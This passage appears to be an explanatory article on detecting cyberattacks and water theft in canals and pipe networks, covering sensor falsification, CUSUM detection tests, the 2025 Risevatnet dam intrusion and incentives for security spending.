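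The 2006 model helps explain why the readings close to the offtakes are critical for detection. Suppose the thief takes 0.1 cubic metres per second just above the gate between the two pools, and nobody moves the gate. As the level above the gate falls, less water flows through. If the level below the gate stays the same, a drop of only 3.4 millimetres reduces the flow by 0.1 cubic metres per second. The level in the first pool then stops falling, and the shortage passes to the second pool.

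If the level sensor above the gate is accurate, the supervisory layer can calculate that less water is passing through the gate and locate the loss in the first pool. If the sensor falsely shows no drop, the layer calculates that the normal flow is reaching the second pool. The first pool then looks normal, but after about 11 minutes the level in the second starts to fall behind the prediction by 1.2 centimetres an hour. The operator can still detect the theft but may look for it in the wrong pool. To hide it completely, the thief would have to falsify data from the second pool as well.

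One trustworthy reading in the right place can be more useful than several elsewhere, as in Pasqualetti and colleagues' power-grid example. A canal operator would have to work out which readings are most useful from the positions of the gates, offtakes and sensors. Urbina and colleagues recommend stating which components must be trusted for a detector to work, since its results mean little if an attacker controls those components.

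Bedjaoui and colleagues note in the 2008 paper that installing a second sensor at each critical point is expensive and that very few canals have duplicate sensors, so they used a model to check one sensor against another. The model is a good substitute when sensors fail by accident, because several are unlikely to fail in ways that agree. When a thief can alter all the readings on the network, even a duplicate sensor helps only if its data reach the operator by a separate route.

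## How well the lessons for securing physical systems hold up

The canal papers support checking reported data against the physics of the flow, protecting the readings that detection depends on, and assuming that an attacker may know how the detector works. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, a 2016 paper by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, reviewed earlier detection schemes and compared the main types in experiments.

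Their review lists the two 2013 canal papers as one entry and classes them as using a linear model, real data and a test of each residual on its own. No other entry from the control engineering conferences and journals is marked as using real data, and most relied on simulation. But by the review's classification, the canal papers plot the residuals without reporting what share of attacks the scheme caught or how often it raised a false alarm. A canal operator would need both figures before relying on the scheme.

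### Adding up small discrepancies

A *stateless* test compares each residual with a threshold and then forgets it. A *stateful* test also keeps a record of past residuals, so that small discrepancies can add up to an alarm. A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_0 = 0,

S_{k+1} = max(0, S_k + |r_k| - δ),

where r_k is the residual at reading k and δ is an allowance for normal error. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ, and S then returns to zero. Engineers set δ above the average size of the residual in normal operation, which keeps S from growing steadily when nothing is wrong. The detector that Cárdenas and colleagues used on their simulated chemical plant works this way.

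The thief described earlier hides a falling level in one pool, so the level in the next pool falls behind the prediction by 1.2 centimetres an hour. Without noise, if the operator reads that level once an hour and predicts each reading from the one before, a stateless test with a threshold of 1.5 centimetres never raises an alarm. A CUSUM test with δ = 0.7 and τ = 2 adds 0.5 to its sum at each reading. The sum reaches 2.5 at the fifth reading, passing τ, and the test raises the alarm after about five hours, when the thief has taken some 1,800 cubic metres of water.

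The accumulating test, CUSUM, also restricts an attacker who knows the settings and falsifies both levels. Under the stateless test, every false reading can differ from the prediction by 1.5 centimetres. Each prediction starts from the last false reading, so the differences can add up to 36 centimetres in a day. Under CUSUM, the first false reading can differ by 2.7 centimetres but each later one by only 0.7, so the daily total is at most 18.8 centimetres.

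The word "stateless" slightly understates the method in Part II, because it describes only the alarm test. An observer's estimate already depends partly on past errors, although their effect fades quickly when the observer has a high gain, and such an observer could miss a small, persistent loss. Adding CUSUM would require storing one more number for each residual.

### Measuring the damage that goes undetected

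Researchers often score a detector by the share of attacks it catches. That score is useless when attackers know the detector, because they choose only attacks that stay below its threshold. Urbina and colleagues instead measured how far such an attacker could push a system in a given time, and weighed this against the average time between false alarms.

Experiments at a room-sized water treatment plant show why it matters how a detector is judged. In the first trials, a simple linear model with a stateful test caught every attack on the plant's acidity control. The researchers then designed attacks to evade the detector. Even with a more detailed linear model, the water could become acidic enough to damage the filter membranes in less than three minutes. With a nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. Part II's tests on a range of canal attacks need the same caution, because a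 good result against chosen attacks does not show how much water a thief who adapted to the detector could take.

The experiment closest to a canal used a water tank, whose level obeys

A dh/dt = q_in - q_out,

where h is the level and A is the area of the tank's base. This is the integrator-delay model without the delay. The attacks made the tank look less full than it was, so the controller kept filling it. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, a large amount of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. With CUSUM, a setting that produced a false alarm every 170 minutes on average prevented any spill.

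Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day. They also estimated it from only eight hours of normal operation, which would have contained about three false alarms. The comparison between the two tests is therefore more convincing than the exact rate.

CUSUM's advantage also appeared in data from a working water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. The researchers recorded the facility's network traffic, without attacking it, and calculated how far false readings could depart from the truth without raising an alarm. They found that this distance shrank when they predicted a signal from a closely related signal as well as from its own past, but only if the attacker controlled just one of the two. This finding supports the canal papers' concern with critical sensors, since an accurate reading from a neighbouring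 pool limits how far a false one can depart from the truth undetected.

In simulations of power-grid frequency, models that used both commands and readings limited the damage about ten times better than models that used past readings alone. CUSUM again did better than the stateless test, except at settings that would have produced a false alarm every few seconds.

Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that none of these improvements helps when the false data agree exactly with the model. An operator who adopts CUSUM therefore still needs trustworthy sensors in the right places.

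### Attacks on gates and attacks on sensors

At Gignac, the researchers interfered with both sensors and gates. Urbina and colleagues found that an attack on an actuator, such as a gate or pump, is harder to hide than one on a sensor. An attacker who falsifies a sensor chooses the exact number the detector receives, but one who interferes with an actuator must wait for the physical system to respond, and the response also depends on what other users do.

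They tested this in the power-grid simulation because the rapid switching needed for a hidden attack would have damaged the real pumps in their plant. With a proportional-only controller, an attacker could hold the frequency away from its 60 hertz target without detection. With a PI controller, the integral term built up a correction until the frequency returned to 60 hertz, although it could stray far from the target first. Attacks on sensors had the same lasting effect with either controller.

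The simulated attacker knew in advance how much electricity consumers would use, so a real attacker would probably find actuator attacks even harder. Farmers opening and closing offtakes would create similar uncertainty on a canal. A canal's PI controllers should also correct much of the lasting effect of a misplaced gate if the level readings are accurate and another gate can move. This is a reason to protect the level sensors first, though the study did not test canal gates.

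### From open canals to pressurized pipes

Unlike canal pools, the pipes in a city network stay full and store almost no extra water. In the model used by Albustami and Taha, the flow into a junction equals the flow out plus local demand at every time step, and only the tanks fill and empty. The pressure lost to friction along a pipe is proportional to the flow raised to the power of 1.852.

The operator of a pipe network can check many readings against one another at a single moment, whereas a canal operator has to allow for delays and changes in storage. Pipe networks also often contain loops, which give water several routes between two points. Albustami and Taha found that false readings are easier to make consistent in networks that branch like a tree, as canals usually do, because fewer readings have to agree. But the delays between canal pools give the defender an extra check that their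 pipe model lacks, so the results may not apply directly to canals.

Their main tests used Net1, a standard simulated network with 12 pipes. They compared attacks that both fit the hydraulic equations and evaded the detector with attacks that did only one of these, and with random falsification. In the main test, false readings could differ from the true ones by up to 10%. The attack lasted from hour 11 to hour 20 of a simulated day, and a program used the readings to schedule the pump.

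The attack that satisfied both checks raised pumping costs by 7–15%. For the first four hours it could not increase the apparent flow or demand without being detected, probably because the pump was off. Attacks that ignored the hydraulics left up to 400 gallons a minute (about 25 litres per second) unaccounted for, which a basic water balance would reveal immediately. Random falsification did the most damage and was the easiest to catch, but many utilities lack even basic checks.

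These results support checking data against physics. A balance check exposed crude falsification without any statistical test, but it could not expose false readings that balanced. CUSUM also constrained the attacker more than a chi-squared test, which combines all the residuals from one moment into a single number. Albustami and Taha's CUSUM test both monitored each sensor separately and added up errors over time, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from adding up errors.

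On the larger Net3 network, false readings within 5% of the true values raised the day's costs by 62.74%. That figure is probably too high for a real utility, because the simulated pump could run at almost any speed, even near zero. Utilities normally set a minimum speed to keep pumps efficient and avoid mechanical problems. The account of Net1 is also inconsistent, with five sensors in one passage and thirteen in another, so it is hard to judge how closely the network was monitored during the attack. The model includes noisy measurements but not uncertainty about the pipes.

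Albustami and Taha recommend placing sensors where their readings can check one another, and using independent types of sensor at pump stations and tanks. This resembles the canal papers' advice on critical measurements, although it comes from a different kind of water system.

### The Risevatnet dam and the expert attacker

On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in western Norway. According to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025), the valve released 500 litres of water per second for four hours, about 7,200 cubic metres in total. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) reports that the river could carry the extra water. The owner noticed the problem the same day and reported it to the authorities three days later.

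Investigators thought the hackers had most likely got in through a weak password, according to WaterWorld. A security guard noticed the unusual flow and went to check the valve. The article's author runs a company that sells monitoring of physical equipment, so he has an interest in recommending it, but the guard's discovery shows the value of a check outside the control system.

In August, the head of Norway's Police Security Service (PST) blamed Russian hackers. The Russian embassy in Oslo called such accusations "unfounded and politically motivated", according to The Star's *Norway's security service sees stepped-up Russian espionage in Arctic* (2026). PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) attributes the operation to a pro-Russian group of hacktivists, or hackers with a political cause. It says the operation was unsophisticated and had limited potential for damage but attracted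 considerable attention. Fortune (2026) reports that a three-minute video of the dam's control panel had appeared on the messaging service Telegram.

These hackers had little in common with the expert thief in Part I. They wanted people to know what they had done, and none of these accounts mentions false sensor readings. The extra flow was five times the amount stolen in the canal example, so a simple flow meter with its own alarm could probably have detected it without a bank of observers.

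A joint advisory by CISA and other American and partner agencies, *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, finds that these hacktivists often misunderstand the processes they disrupt and cannot predict the effects, but have still caused physical damage. Most often, operators temporarily lost their view of the process and had to manage it by hand. Some intruders also cleared alarms from the operators' screens, so an alarm from a flow model should also reach staff by a separate route.

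The agencies advise operators to take control equipment off the public internet, separate it from office networks and require strong, unique passwords, with a second proof of identity where possible. Operators who have not taken these steps should probably do so before building a detailed flow model. These measures offer less protection against insiders like those at Panoche.

Publicised incidents are also a poor sample of all attacks. Hacktivists advertise their successes and often exaggerate them, while a successful water thief stays quiet. Albustami and Taha note that many attacks go unnoticed, or that utilities keep them secret to protect their reputation. The Risevatnet incident therefore cannot show that expert attacks are rare. Assuming an expert attacker is still a good way to find a detector's limits, but it does little to show which attack an operator is most likely to face.

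### Why operators may spend too little

Even simple protection costs money, and the operator who pays may not receive all the benefit. In *On Cyber Security for Networked Control Systems*, Amin modeled this problem as a game between operators whose systems share risks through a network. Each operator first decides whether to invest in security, then runs its system to minimize average operating costs. An insecure system raises the risk for the others, which economists call a negative externality.

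A simplified example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Two canal operators share a network, and a successful attack would cost either of them $100,000. If neither has protection, each faces a 20% chance of a direct attack and a further 15% chance that an attack on the other will spread to it. Adding the two risks, for simplicity, gives 35%. Protection costs $25,000 and removes an operator's direct risk and the risk that an attack on it will spread to the other.

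Protection costs an operator $25,000. It reduces the operator's own expected losses by $20,000 and its neighbour's by $15,000, so it is worth buying only when both savings are counted. If each operator considers only its own budget, neither invests and each expects to lose $35,000. Each would be $10,000 better off if both invested, because it would pay $25,000 instead.

A subsidy of a little over $5,000 each would make protection worthwhile for both operators, and a rule requiring protection would have the same effect. Amin concludes that public incentives for more security are desirable over a wide range of the game's parameters. The case for incentives is weaker where systems share little. If the chance of an attack spreading in the example were only 3%, the total benefit would be $23,000, which is less than the cost, so a subsidy would waste money.

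Operators' risks can also be linked even when they do not share a network. The thesis points out that infrastructure systems increasingly use the same off-the-shelf technology, and therefore have the same software bugs. At Risevatnet, the owner suffered little physical damage. Much of the effect was public alarm, which the owner had little financial reason to prevent.

WaterWorld provides some evidence that spending is low in practice. It reports that water utilities often postpone investment in cyber security, which it describes as optional, unlike meeting water-quality standards. But it also describes utilities that lack money and specialist staff, which could explain the delay without any externality. Subsidies could help in either case, whereas a small canal operator might struggle to follow a rule that came without funding.
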